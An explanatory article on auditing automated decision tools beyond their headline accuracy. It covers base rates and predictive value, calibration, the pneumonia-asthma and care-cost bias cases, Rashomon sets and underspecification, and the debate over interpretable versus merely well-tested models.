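# Auditing how automated decision tools work, beyond their reported accuracy

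## What an accuracy figure measures and what a stated mechanism is

An automated decision tool is software that scores, ranks or classifies people or events so that someone can act on the result. Judges consult these tools when setting bail, hospitals use them to spot patients who are getting worse, and welfare offices use them to pick which claims to investigate. Most produce a risk score, a number meant to express how likely an outcome is for one person or case. The company that sells a tool is its vendor, and the organisation that uses it on people is its deployer. Auditing a tool means checking, from outside, whether what the vendor and the deployer say about it is true.

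Descriptions of automated decision tools are usually brief. In one invented example, a woman applies to rent a flat, and the letting agency uses software to score her risk of falling seriously behind on the rent within a year. Her score is high and the agency turns her down. When she asks why, the agency sends her the vendor's leaflet, which gives an accuracy figure of 90% and a one-paragraph description. According to that paragraph, the tool predicts serious rent arrears from income, employment and rental history, combines these using a weighted formula, and leaves the final decision to a trained agent.

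An accuracy figure measures how often a tool is right, while a stated mechanism is a description of how it works, so neither can confirm the other. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US standards institute NIST, makes this distinction: "Explanation accuracy is a distinct concept from decision accuracy." A tool can be right for undisclosed reasons, or follow its published method exactly and still be wrong. According to the report, researchers have standard measures for whether a decision is correct, but measures for whether an explanation is correct were still under development at the time.

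### What the percentage counts

A risk score becomes a decision when someone picks a threshold and treats everyone above it as high risk. Once the outcomes are known, each person falls into one of four groups, and the table of the four counts is called a confusion matrix. Suppose the vendor tested the rental tool on 10,000 tenants, 200 of whom fell seriously behind. The tool flagged 90% of those 200 and cleared 90% of everyone else.

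| | Fell behind | Kept paying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 (true positives, TP) | 980 (false positives, FP) | 1,160 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 8,820 (true negatives, TN) | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The common measures are all fractions of this table.

- Base rate is the share of all cases in which the outcome really occurs: (TP + FN) / total = 200 / 10,000 = 2%.
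- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the tool gets right: (TP + TN) / total = 9,000 / 10,000 = 90%.
- Sensitivity is the share of real positives that the tool flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 180 / 200 = 90%.
- Specificity is the share of real negatives that it leaves alone: TN / (TN + FP) = 8,820 / 9,800 = 90%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are real positives: TP / (TP + FP) = 180 / 1,160 = 15.5%.

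The leaflet is truthful, since the tool gets nine tenants in ten right. But the tool flagged the woman with the high score, so the relevant figure for her is the 15.5%. About 84 or 85 of every 100 people it flags would have paid their rent. A program that always answered "no" would miss all 200 defaulters and still classify 9,800 of the 10,000 tenants correctly, an accuracy of 98%.

The arithmetic is correct. Ten percent of a very large group is 980 people here, which is more than the 180 people who make up ninety percent of a very small one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), which reviews 32 performance measures, describes the difference as one of direction. Sensitivity and specificity work backward from the outcome, which nobody knows when the score arrives, while positive predictive value works forward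 from the flag.

Looking forward requires the base rate. If p stands for the base rate,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

With sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, the same software has a positive predictive value of 15.5% when the base rate is 2%, 69% when it is 20%, and 90% when it is 50%. A predictive value reported without the base rate of the group it was measured on is therefore of very little use to a deployer in predicting results for a different group.

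People have known about this problem since at least 1884, when John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes across 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996) reconstructs the episode in *The Finley Affair*. Of Finley's 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley had forecast a tornado 100 times and been right 28 times, and tornadoes had occurred on 51 occasions in all.

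Finley's forecasts were still informative, since a tornado was about fifteen times as likely when he forecast one as it was in general. The philosopher Charles Peirce, who joined the argument that November, proposed a measure that equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Finley scores 0.52 on it, the forecaster who always says no scores zero, and the rental tool scores 0.8. The tool's flag is informative too. Flagged applicants have a 15.5% risk, compared with 2% for applicants overall.

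Whether that is enough to act on depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Accuracy figures don't account for this, and neither does Peirce's measure, which gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. Van Calster and colleagues ask how many false positives a decision-maker would accept for one true positive. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use it with a threshold of 10%, which amounts to accepting up to nine women with benign tumours in advanced surgery for each woman whose tumour is malignant. The rental tool wrongly flags 5.4 tenants for each defaulter it catches, so at the nine-to-one ratio it does better than flagging nobody. Someone who thinks it wrong to refuse more than three reliable tenants to avoid one defaulter should prefer the program that flags nobody.

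### Ranking people and getting the probability right

Apart from the base rate, all the measures in the list depend on where somebody put the threshold. Two others describe the scores themselves, and vendors of medical and criminal-justice tools quote one of them constantly. It is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name is forbidding but the meaning is simple. Pair every real positive with every real negative (200 × 9,800, or 1.96 million pairs, in the rental example) and count the share of pairs in which the positive has the higher score, with ties counting half:

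AUROC = pairs in which the positive scores higher / all pairs.

A tool that guesses at random gets an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. Van Calster and colleagues defend AUROC against critics who call it misleading for rare outcomes, but they are equally firm that no AUROC threshold establishes that a model is useful.

One reason is that the AUROC uses only the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if someone divided every ADNEX probability by 100, the AUROC would not move at all, though a woman almost certain to have cancer would now see a risk of under 1%. The property that such a change destroys is calibration. A tool is well calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a probability of x, the share who go on to have the outcome is also x. A crude first check divides the number of events that occurred by the number that the tool's probabilities add up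 to:

observed-to-expected ratio = events observed / sum of predicted probabilities.

A ratio of 1 means that the probabilities are right on average, though they may still be too high for some people and too low for others.

ADNEX shows that a model can do well on one of the two properties and poorly on the other. Among 894 women from outside the original study population, 434 had malignant tumours. The model had a high AUROC of 0.91, but its observed-to-expected ratio was 1.23, meaning there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. Van Calster and colleagues then rescaled the probabilities to correct this. At the 10% threshold, the corrected model caught a larger share of the cancers but raised more false alarms, and its accuracy fell. An auditor comparing the two versions on accuracy alone would have wrongly chosen the original, even though its probabilities underestimated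 the risk of cancer.

The test on the 894 women was an external validation, which Van Calster and colleagues define as a test on people from a different place, period or setting than the development data. Researchers recruited these women between 2015 and 2019, while the model's development data ended in 2012. A maker can still pick a favourable place or period, so an auditor needs to count a test as external only if the maker neither chose the data nor trained the tool on it. An accuracy figure depends on the people in the test as well as the tool, so the rental applicant can ask which people the leaflet's 90% is based on.

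### Four claims in one paragraph

The leaflet's description of how the tool works is its stated mechanism. The description makes four claims, and it is more useful to assess them separately than to accept or reject them together, because any one could be false on its own and each needs different evidence.

The target is what the tool predicts, which the leaflet says is serious rent arrears. Suppose the vendor had no access to rent ledgers, so it trained the software on eviction cases in court records. A court filing would then be a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters. The 90% would be the tool's accuracy at predicting filings, which can differ from serious arrears because some landlords go to court after one missed payment and others wait half a year.

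The stated mechanism also lists the inputs, here income, employment and rental history. This list implies that the tool uses nothing else, such as a postcode or an age. People tend to forget that it also implies the listed inputs affect the result. Software can collect a person's employment record and give it no weight.

The rule is the way the inputs combine into a score. "A weighted formula" suggests that a good income can make up for a thin rental history. If the code also automatically gives the highest score to anyone with a past court case, the leaflet describes the rule incorrectly, even if every input it lists is correct.

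The last part of the mechanism is the process, which covers the version of the software that actually runs and what people do with its output. The agency may be running software two updates older than the version the leaflet describes. The trained agent may have the power to overrule a score and never use it. The process lies outside the software, and good performance figures do not make it safe to ignore. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) found that medical prediction models can keep good discrimination or calibration after deployment and still harm patients through self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, if doctors withhold treatment from patients who are predicted to do badly, those patients do badly and the model looks accurate.

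An accuracy figure does little to show whether a vendor's description of how its model works is true, since models that rely on quite different things can be equally accurate. A short description can leave things out and still be true. Phillips and colleagues allow for simple explanations that omit detail for lay readers, and they note that the most complete explanation may be useless to the person who asked for it. The auditor is checking whether what the vendor did say is true.

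Some claims need rewording before anyone can test them. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which adapts the practice of financial auditors, requires criteria that let an auditor form an unambiguous opinion from accessible evidence. To meet that standard, the claim "A trained agent makes the final decision" would need to be reworded, for example as "Agents open the full application before refusing a flagged applicant, and the system logs when they do."

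### What the auditor gets to see

An auditor's access determines which of the four claims she can test. The vendor and deployer may grant that access voluntarily, or a court or regulator may force them to. Five kinds of access matter for the cases in criminal justice, medicine, welfare and hiring.

- Documentation: she can pin down exactly what the vendor and deployer claim, and look for contradictions.
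- Past scores: she can check whether the published rule reproduces them and, if she also has the outcomes, recompute every performance figure.
- The right to submit cases: she can alter one feature of a case, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the score moves.
- Source code: she can read the rule as the programmers wrote it, including steps that no manual mentions.
- The trained model with its data: she can examine what the model learned, from which examples, and what its makers used as the target.

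An auditor needs true outcomes as well as past scores to measure a tool's errors. *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes seven levels of access and places a tool's outputs alone one level below outputs together with true outcomes. With the outputs alone, an auditor of the rental tool could show that it flags young applicants more often than old ones, but not that it is wrong about them more often.

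Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that a meaningful audit requires at least the right to submit cases, which computer scientists call black-box access. The same training data or model design can produce many models that behave differently, so inspecting only the data or design doesn't show what the finished tool does. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this access is not enough for a rigorous audit. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors rely on hunches about which ones matter, and a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

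The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur say that query access is not always sufficient and that it reveals nothing about what the developers intended. For the rental tool, whether query access is enough depends mostly on which of the four claims is being tested. Submitting cases is a very good way to test the inputs and a fair way to test a simple rule. It cannot establish whether the vendor trained the tool on arrears or on court filings, which requires examining the training data, or what the agents do with a flag, which requires examining how the agency's office works.

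More access should also justify more confidence, and some proposals tie the level of assurance an auditor can give to the access they had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a scheme for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI systems, allows an auditor with a few weeks of query access and a little internal information to give "limited assurance". "High assurance" requires years of oversight and full access to the system's inner workings.

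### Testing a claim against the evidence

Cen and Alur suggest thinking of an audit as a hypothesis test, which statisticians use to decide whether data are strong enough to reject an assumption. The auditor starts from a presumption (the null hypothesis), decides how much risk of wrongly rejecting it she will accept, and then gathers evidence. She also needs a model, a set of assumptions about how the evidence was produced.

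Suppose the vendor of the rental tool claims a sensitivity of 90%, and the auditor obtains the tool's scores for 50 tenants who fell behind. If the claim is true, the tool should have missed about five. A tool with 90% sensitivity would miss nine or more almost 6% of the time, and ten or more about 2.5% of the time. If the auditor presumes that the claim is true and tolerates a 5% risk of rejecting it wrongly, she rejects it when the tool has missed ten or more.

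If the presumption is reversed, the vendor has to show that the sensitivity is above 90%. A tool with a sensitivity of exactly 90% would, by chance, miss two or fewer out of 50 about 11% of the time, and one or none about 3% of the time. At the same 5% tolerance, the vendor therefore succeeds only with one miss or none. With two to nine misses, the claim stands or fails depending on who carries the burden of proof. Cen and Alur note that this also affects how people behave before the audit begins, because a company that enjoys the benefit of the doubt has an incentive to hand over as little data as it can.

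Passing the test does not show that a claim is true. If the rental tool's real sensitivity were only 80%, it would still miss fewer than ten of the 50 about 44% of the time, and the auditor would have no grounds to reject the vendor's 90%. More cases would help, but they are hard to collect when the outcome is rare. At a base rate of 2%, she has to follow some 2,500 tenants to find 50 who fall behind. The calculation also assumes that the 50 are a fair sample, so the percentages above are meaningless if the agency picked them.

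Testing a claim about the mechanism sometimes takes much less evidence. If the vendor says that postcode plays no part in the score, a single pair of applications that differ only in postcode but receive different scores refutes the claim, provided that the tool always gives the same application the same score. If the scores match, postcode may still matter for other applicants, so the auditor has to try many pairs, covering the kinds of people the tool is used to assess.

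It also matters who produced the evidence. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* distinguishes direct assessment, in which the auditor runs the tests, from indirect verification, in which the audited company runs them and the auditor reviews the paperwork. According to the paper, indirect verification is more efficient for companies with their own audit teams, but direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping. In *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, Hasan, Brown and colleagues reserve the word "audit" for an independent evaluation on behalf of the public or another outside party, and call it an "assessment" when the organisation under review is the client. Their own work has consisted of assessments, and confidentiality agreements prevent them from publishing examples. Similarly, an evaluation of the tool that scored the rental applicant may exist, but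 she may have no right to read it.

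## Accurate health models that relied on the wrong thing

Researchers rarely get to see both how well a tool predicts and what it relies on. In two medical cases they did, and each tool predicted well but had a hidden fault that made it unsafe or unfair for its planned use. The first case involved models that estimated whether a pneumonia patient would die, and the second involved a commercial score used to pick patients for extra care.

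### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s research project, Cost-Effective HealthCare, that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which pass the inputs through layers of learned weights that nobody can usefully interpret. On one of the project's datasets, the networks reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that gives each input a single weight and adds up the results. The researchers still considered the networks too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

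Their worry came from another method they were testing, which wrote its findings as if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other patients. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so the team asked them about the rule. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and these patients probably also noticed breathing trouble sooner and got to a doctor faster. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

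The rule accurately described past patients, but using it to decide admissions would have been dangerous. Hospitals would have sent home the kind of patients who had survived because they were kept in hospital.

The test data could not have exposed this. The team had set some patients aside for testing, but those patients had received the same kind of care as the ones in the training data. Asthmatic patients in the test set had also gone to intensive care and survived, so a model that counted asthma as a good sign scored better for doing so. The records and the admissions decision involve two different probabilities:

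- The records show the probability of death given a patient's features *and the care such patients usually get*.
- The decision needs the probability of death given the same features *if the hospital sends the patient home*.

The two differ greatly for asthmatic patients. Validating the model at another hospital would not have helped either, unless that hospital treated asthma differently. Correcting the rule would make a model safer but less accurate on the test data.

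Caruana and his co-authors reason that if the rule-based system had learned the pattern, the neural networks certainly had too. This inference is sensible, but they report no direct test of it, such as comparing a network's risk predictions for the same patient with and without asthma. Nobody deployed the networks, so the case is a near miss. The team knew several ways to repair the asthma problem, but rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed repairing. They thought pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment, leading a network to predict a lower risk for them.

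### Reading a model one term at a time

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a method that is both accurate and readable. The data covered 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352, using 46 features such as age, temperature and blood test results. Their preferred model builds a patient's score by addition:

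score = baseline + one term for each feature + one term for each of a few pairs of features.

Each single-feature term is a curve that someone can print and look at. The horizontal axis is the feature, say body temperature, and the height of the curve is the number of points it adds to the score or takes away. A standard formula then turns the total into a probability:

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

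A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point. One point raises the risk from about 11% to about 25% for a patient otherwise at the base rate. The model has 56 terms, 46 for individual features and ten for pairs of features, few enough for a doctor to review them all.

| Model | AUROC on the pneumonia test set |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many decision trees averaged) | 0.846 |
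| Boosted trees (many small trees added in sequence) | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairs | 0.857 |

The readable models scored highest, though the differences are small. The 1990s networks had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on this dataset, so the best readable model roughly matched them too.

The auditor reads each term and asks a specialist whether its direction would still make sense if the hospital acted on it. If not, the auditor looks for the cause in how doctors treated the patients or recorded the data. The asthma term was easy to spot because it lowered the score. Someone could fix it by deleting the term or redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also looked suspicious because both appeared to protect patients, perhaps for the same reason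 as asthma. The heart rate curve had a strange shape, and the researchers found that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, apparently because whoever compiled the data had entered zero for any normal reading.

This method has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. The curves show associations, and they can change when someone adds or removes another feature. What readers notice in the curves also depends on what they already believe. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted medical knowledge, but the 1990s team did not notice the patterns for lung disease and chest pain, even though it also had readable models. Large models are also hard to examine in full. For a hospital readmission model with 3,956 features, the same researchers looked only at the six most important terms for each of three patients.

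If a vendor refuses to show its model, an outside auditor can train a readable one on the same data. She then learns which patterns the data contain, but not which of them the vendor's tool uses.

A term like the one for asthma can still be useful for some purposes. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for patients' care would want a model that predicts asthmatic pneumonia patients will usually survive. In the rental leaflet's terms, the inputs and the rule could be exactly as described, and the problem would be using a prediction about treated patients to decide whom to treat.

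### Cost in place of illness

Unlike the pneumonia models, the care-management score predicted the wrong event. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose who gets in. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used commercial tool. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

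The researchers worked with a large academic hospital, which gave them unusually good access to the tool's inputs, its scores, the quantity it was trained to predict, and the patients' later medical records. Their main sample covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctor, who decided whether to enrol them.

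The vendor said the tool was meant to find people with complex health needs. It used a patient's total medical costs in the following year as a proxy for illness, and predicted those costs from a year of insurance claims. The inputs included diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race.

To test the proxy, Obermeyer and colleagues grouped patients by score and asked whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill. They wrote the condition for an unbiased score as an equation:

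average outcome given score R, for Black patients = average outcome given score R, for White patients.

An auditor can put any outcome into this equation, and the result depends heavily on which one she chooses. The tool passed when the outcome was cost, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost similar amounts. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the figures were also close among the highest scores. But the tool failed when the outcome was illness, because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at the same score.

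The two results fit together because less money is spent on Black patients who are equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers suggest other causes, including transport, time off work, distrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudices. Whatever the cause, a tool that predicts these costs correctly will underrate how ill Black patients are, and making it predict cost more accurately would not help.

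To measure how much this affected admission to the programme, the researchers ran a simulation with the cutoff at the 97th percentile. They compared a White patient just above the cutoff with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

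This result does not show the effect of giving the tool a better target, although Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe it that way in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*. The simulation could use how ill each patient turned out to be, which no tool knows in advance. Obermeyer and his co-authors tested a change of target separately. They trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted, then looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

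| Trained to predict | Share of all costs captured | Share of all active chronic conditions captured | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness therefore raised the Black share from 14.1% to 26.7%. The share nearly doubled, though the increase was much smaller than in the simulation. The three models differ by only a few percentage points on the measures of predictive performance.

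Doctors had the final say over most patients, but their judgement corrected only a small part of the problem. In the study, Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

Cost was an ordinary target to choose. The programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. Evaluations of that kind could have continued for years without finding the fault. The vendor repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the fault. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the vendor and the researchers replaced the target with an index combining health and cost,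 the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

### Many models, one accuracy figure

Even a properly run accuracy test would not have revealed either fault. More generally, very different models can be equally accurate. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called this problem the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same killing.

Researchers make the idea precise by defining a Rashomon set, the set of all models whose error is within a small margin of the best. *Can we Agree?* (2023) writes it as follows:

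R(F, f\*, ε) = { f in F such that L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε }.

F is the family of models being considered, L(f) is the error of a model f, f\* is the best model in F, and ε is the margin. If the best model is wrong 12% of the time and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F that is wrong at most 13% of the time.

In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) show how varied the members can be. They used credit records that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, released for a competition to predict loan defaults. They trained several types of model on 23 features and measured how much each one relied on a feature by scrambling that feature's values across the applicants. A reliance of 1.18 means that scrambling raised the model's error by 18%, and 1.00 means that the error did not rise.

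| Model | Test accuracy | Reliance on an outside risk estimate | Reliance on recent credit inquiries | Reliance on share of credit limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The accuracies varied by about two percentage points from one test sample to the next, so the four models are practically equal in accuracy. Yet the share of the credit limit in use is the most important input in one model and has no effect in another. A lender using any of the four could truthfully report an accuracy of 73%.

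Equally accurate models can also disagree about individual people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. If one model would accept a loan applicant and another would reject them, the result depends on which model the lender chose, and the lender can't justify that choice by accuracy.

Underspecification is a related fault in how people build models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on test data from the same source. The model the vendor gets then depends on something arbitrary, often the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting weights.

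One of their experiments used a model that predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients up to 48 hours ahead, trained on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained 15 versions, with five random seeds for each of three network variants. On a measure suited to rare events, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6. The researchers then shifted the time of day of every entry in the test records and removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. These changes should have had little effect on a model that tracked the state of the kidneys, although kidney function does vary somewhat over the day. Instead, performance fell, and the scores spread out. Two versions that differed only in their random seed were affected very differently, and most of the decisions that flipped in one did not flip in the other. Some versions relied heavily on when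 staff ordered tests, which depends on the routines of the ward, and the usual accuracy test did not reveal which ones. This reliance was unnecessary, since a version trained without the time of day did just as well on that test.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from the asthma case. With underspecification, a sound model is among the most accurate ones, but training may miss it. In the asthma case, the most accurate model on the available data has to include the bad rule, so trying more random seeds would not remove it.

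A hypothetical example shows how an accuracy test can miss the difference between two rules. A health service wants to predict which patients will get worse over the next year. The illness rule flags everyone whose blood tests show a serious long-term disease, while the clinic rule flags everyone who visited a specialist clinic last year. In the district that supplies the test data, nearly everyone with a serious disease attends a clinic. The service then introduces its prediction tool in a district where clinics are far away and many sick people never visit one.

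| | Test district (1,000 cases) | New district (1,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| The rules agree | 960 cases, both right in 860 | 600 cases, both right in 540 |
| The rules disagree | 40 cases, illness rule right in 20, clinic rule right in 20 | 400 cases, illness rule right in 360, clinic rule right in 40 |
| Accuracy of the illness rule | 880 / 1,000 = 88% | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
| Accuracy of the clinic rule | 880 / 1,000 = 88% | 580 / 1,000 = 58% |

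The two rules have the same error in the test district, so they belong to the same Rashomon set however small the margin. They disagree on 4% of patients, which is called predictive multiplicity. If the training procedure could have produced either rule, the procedure is underspecified. A bigger test in the same district would not help choose between them, because both would still score 88% on 100,000 similar cases.

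But the 40 cases on which the rules disagree are useful to an auditor who looks at the outputs and ignores the accuracy. If she knows that the tool follows one of the two rules, she can tell which from any one of these cases, without knowing what happened to the patient.

### Whether tested accuracy is enough

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether it matters that nobody can explain how a tool works if the tool has passed demanding tests. They argue about this most in medicine.

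One argument for relying on tests is that doctors already use treatments they can't fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they give lithium to stabilise mood although the reason it helps remains uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. When causes are poorly understood, a careful test is better evidence than a plausible explanation. And if a readable model is less accurate than an unreadable one, choosing it means missed diagnoses. Some authors have therefore called the preference for readable models a "lethal prejudice", a charge that Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) set out to answer in *The virtues of interpretable medical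 AI*.

People on this side also argue that the asthma model correctly predicted who dies under normal care, and might have helped find patients who need more than normal care. In their view, the mistake was planning to use it for a decision on which nobody had tested it. They would test each tool for the exact decision it will inform and forbid other uses.

Computational reliabilism is the most developed philosophical version of the position. Durán and Formanek (2018) proposed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*, and Durán (2025) extends it to machine learning in *Beyond transparency*. Its central claim is that a person is justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it, meaning one that gives true outputs most of the time. She does not need to know how the algorithm works internally, but she needs evidence that it is reliable. Durán sorts this evidence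 into three types: technical performance, the fit between the algorithm and established science, and scrutiny by other researchers through debate and replication.

Accuracy belongs to only one of those types, and Durán argues that it is not enough. His example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It had an AUROC of 0.954, and when Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy dropped to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán still considers it unreliable, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and no accepted body of knowledge connects it to the shape of a face. He also accepts that a tool may be reliable in only some places. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments,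 did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

This makes the theory more plausible but harder to use. Durán leaves open how to weigh conflicting kinds of evidence, so a vendor and an auditor could both appeal to computational reliabilism and reach opposite conclusions about the same tool. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, summarising an earlier paper that applied the theory to medicine, likewise found the indicators of reliability "still quite unclear". That earlier paper warned doctors against blindly following even a reliable system's recommendations.

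The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes the opposing side in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She denies that people usually have to choose between accuracy and readability. When the data are a table of meaningful features, simple and complex methods tend to perform about equally well. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1%. Because her team could read the results, they found errors in the data and improved the predictions by more than 1%. She also reports that a three-rule model is as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score used in American criminal justice.

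Rudin is equally critical of the usual compromise, in which a vendor keeps its unreadable model and adds a second model to explain it. If the second model's predictions match the original's 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in about one case in ten, and nobody knows which cases those are. Even if the predictions always match, the second model may rely on different features and so fail to explain the original faithfully. Rudin's stronger proposal would forbid unreadable models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs as well. The weaker proposal would require anyone introducing an unreadable model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

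Since then, this side has also argued from the Rashomon effect that if many good models exist, some are probably simple. Rudin and colleagues reason that when every complex model has a simple one close to it, a larger set of good models will contain more simple ones. They add that such large sets are common where chance strongly affects the outcome, as in lending, bail and much of healthcare. The organisers of the FICO competition had asked for explanations of unreadable models because they thought no readable model would be accurate enough, but Rudin's group found a decision tree with seven endpoints that was right about 72% of the time, about as often as the best complex models.

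That argument is strong for tables of data but weaker for scans and other images. Rudin concedes that complex networks have major advantages for images, though she thinks builders can make even these networks partly readable. The strongest objection comes from the care-management score. If the vendor had published every weight, a doctor would have seen that chronic disease and past hospital stays raised the score, as one would expect from a measure of illness. The fault was in the target, and a reader can find it only by comparing what the model was trained to predict with what the hospital wanted.

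Hatherley and his co-authors defend readability on different grounds. They think that if clinicians prefer a readable system to a more accurate one they cannot understand, that preference is itself a reason for designers to provide the readable one, since an accurate tool helps nobody if doctors ignore it. This is a fair point about adoption, but it does not show that the doctors' preference leads to better care.

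Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, run several equally accurate models on each case and send it to a human expert when the models' combined answer is close or unstable. In their experiments, far fewer wrong predictions went unchecked than when they audited a single model, though the experts had moderately more cases to review. But they stress that the models can all give the same wrong answer. Models trained on the pneumonia records would probably all have predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, so the check would not have sent those patients to an expert.

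### When the reliability argument holds

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to, because neither Durán nor Rudin would accept the rental leaflet's 90% as sufficient. The argument from reliability works under certain conditions, and each example above fails to meet one of them.

For a tool's test accuracy to hold in use, the people it is used on have to resemble the people in the test. The same clinic rule was right 88% of the time in one district and 58% in the next. An auditor can compare the two populations feature by feature, but she should also check whether features that were correlated in the test data still are. The two districts could have the same number of sick people and clinic visits but differ in who makes the visits.

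The test also has to measure the right target. The care-management score would have kept passing tests of how well it predicted cost. An auditor who suspects that a score relies on a proxy needs a separate measure of health, such as diagnoses and blood tests, and has to compare it with the score within groups, because an average over everyone can hide a gap between the two.

Finally, practice has to stay stable once the tool is in use. This condition is the hardest to meet because people introduce tools to change what they do. The pneumonia models were accurate as long as hospitals kept sending asthmatic patients to intensive care, and acting on the predictions would have ended that practice. Accuracy on past records cannot show what will happen after such a change.

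For the same reason, the comparison with drugs gives vendors limited support. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others and count who recovers, so the trial tests the effect of using the drug. An accuracy figure from old records tests only whether the predictions match what happened when nobody was using the tool. An equivalent trial would let some hospitals use the tool while others carried on as before, and compare how many patients died. Careful defenders of the reliability argument ask for trials of this kind.

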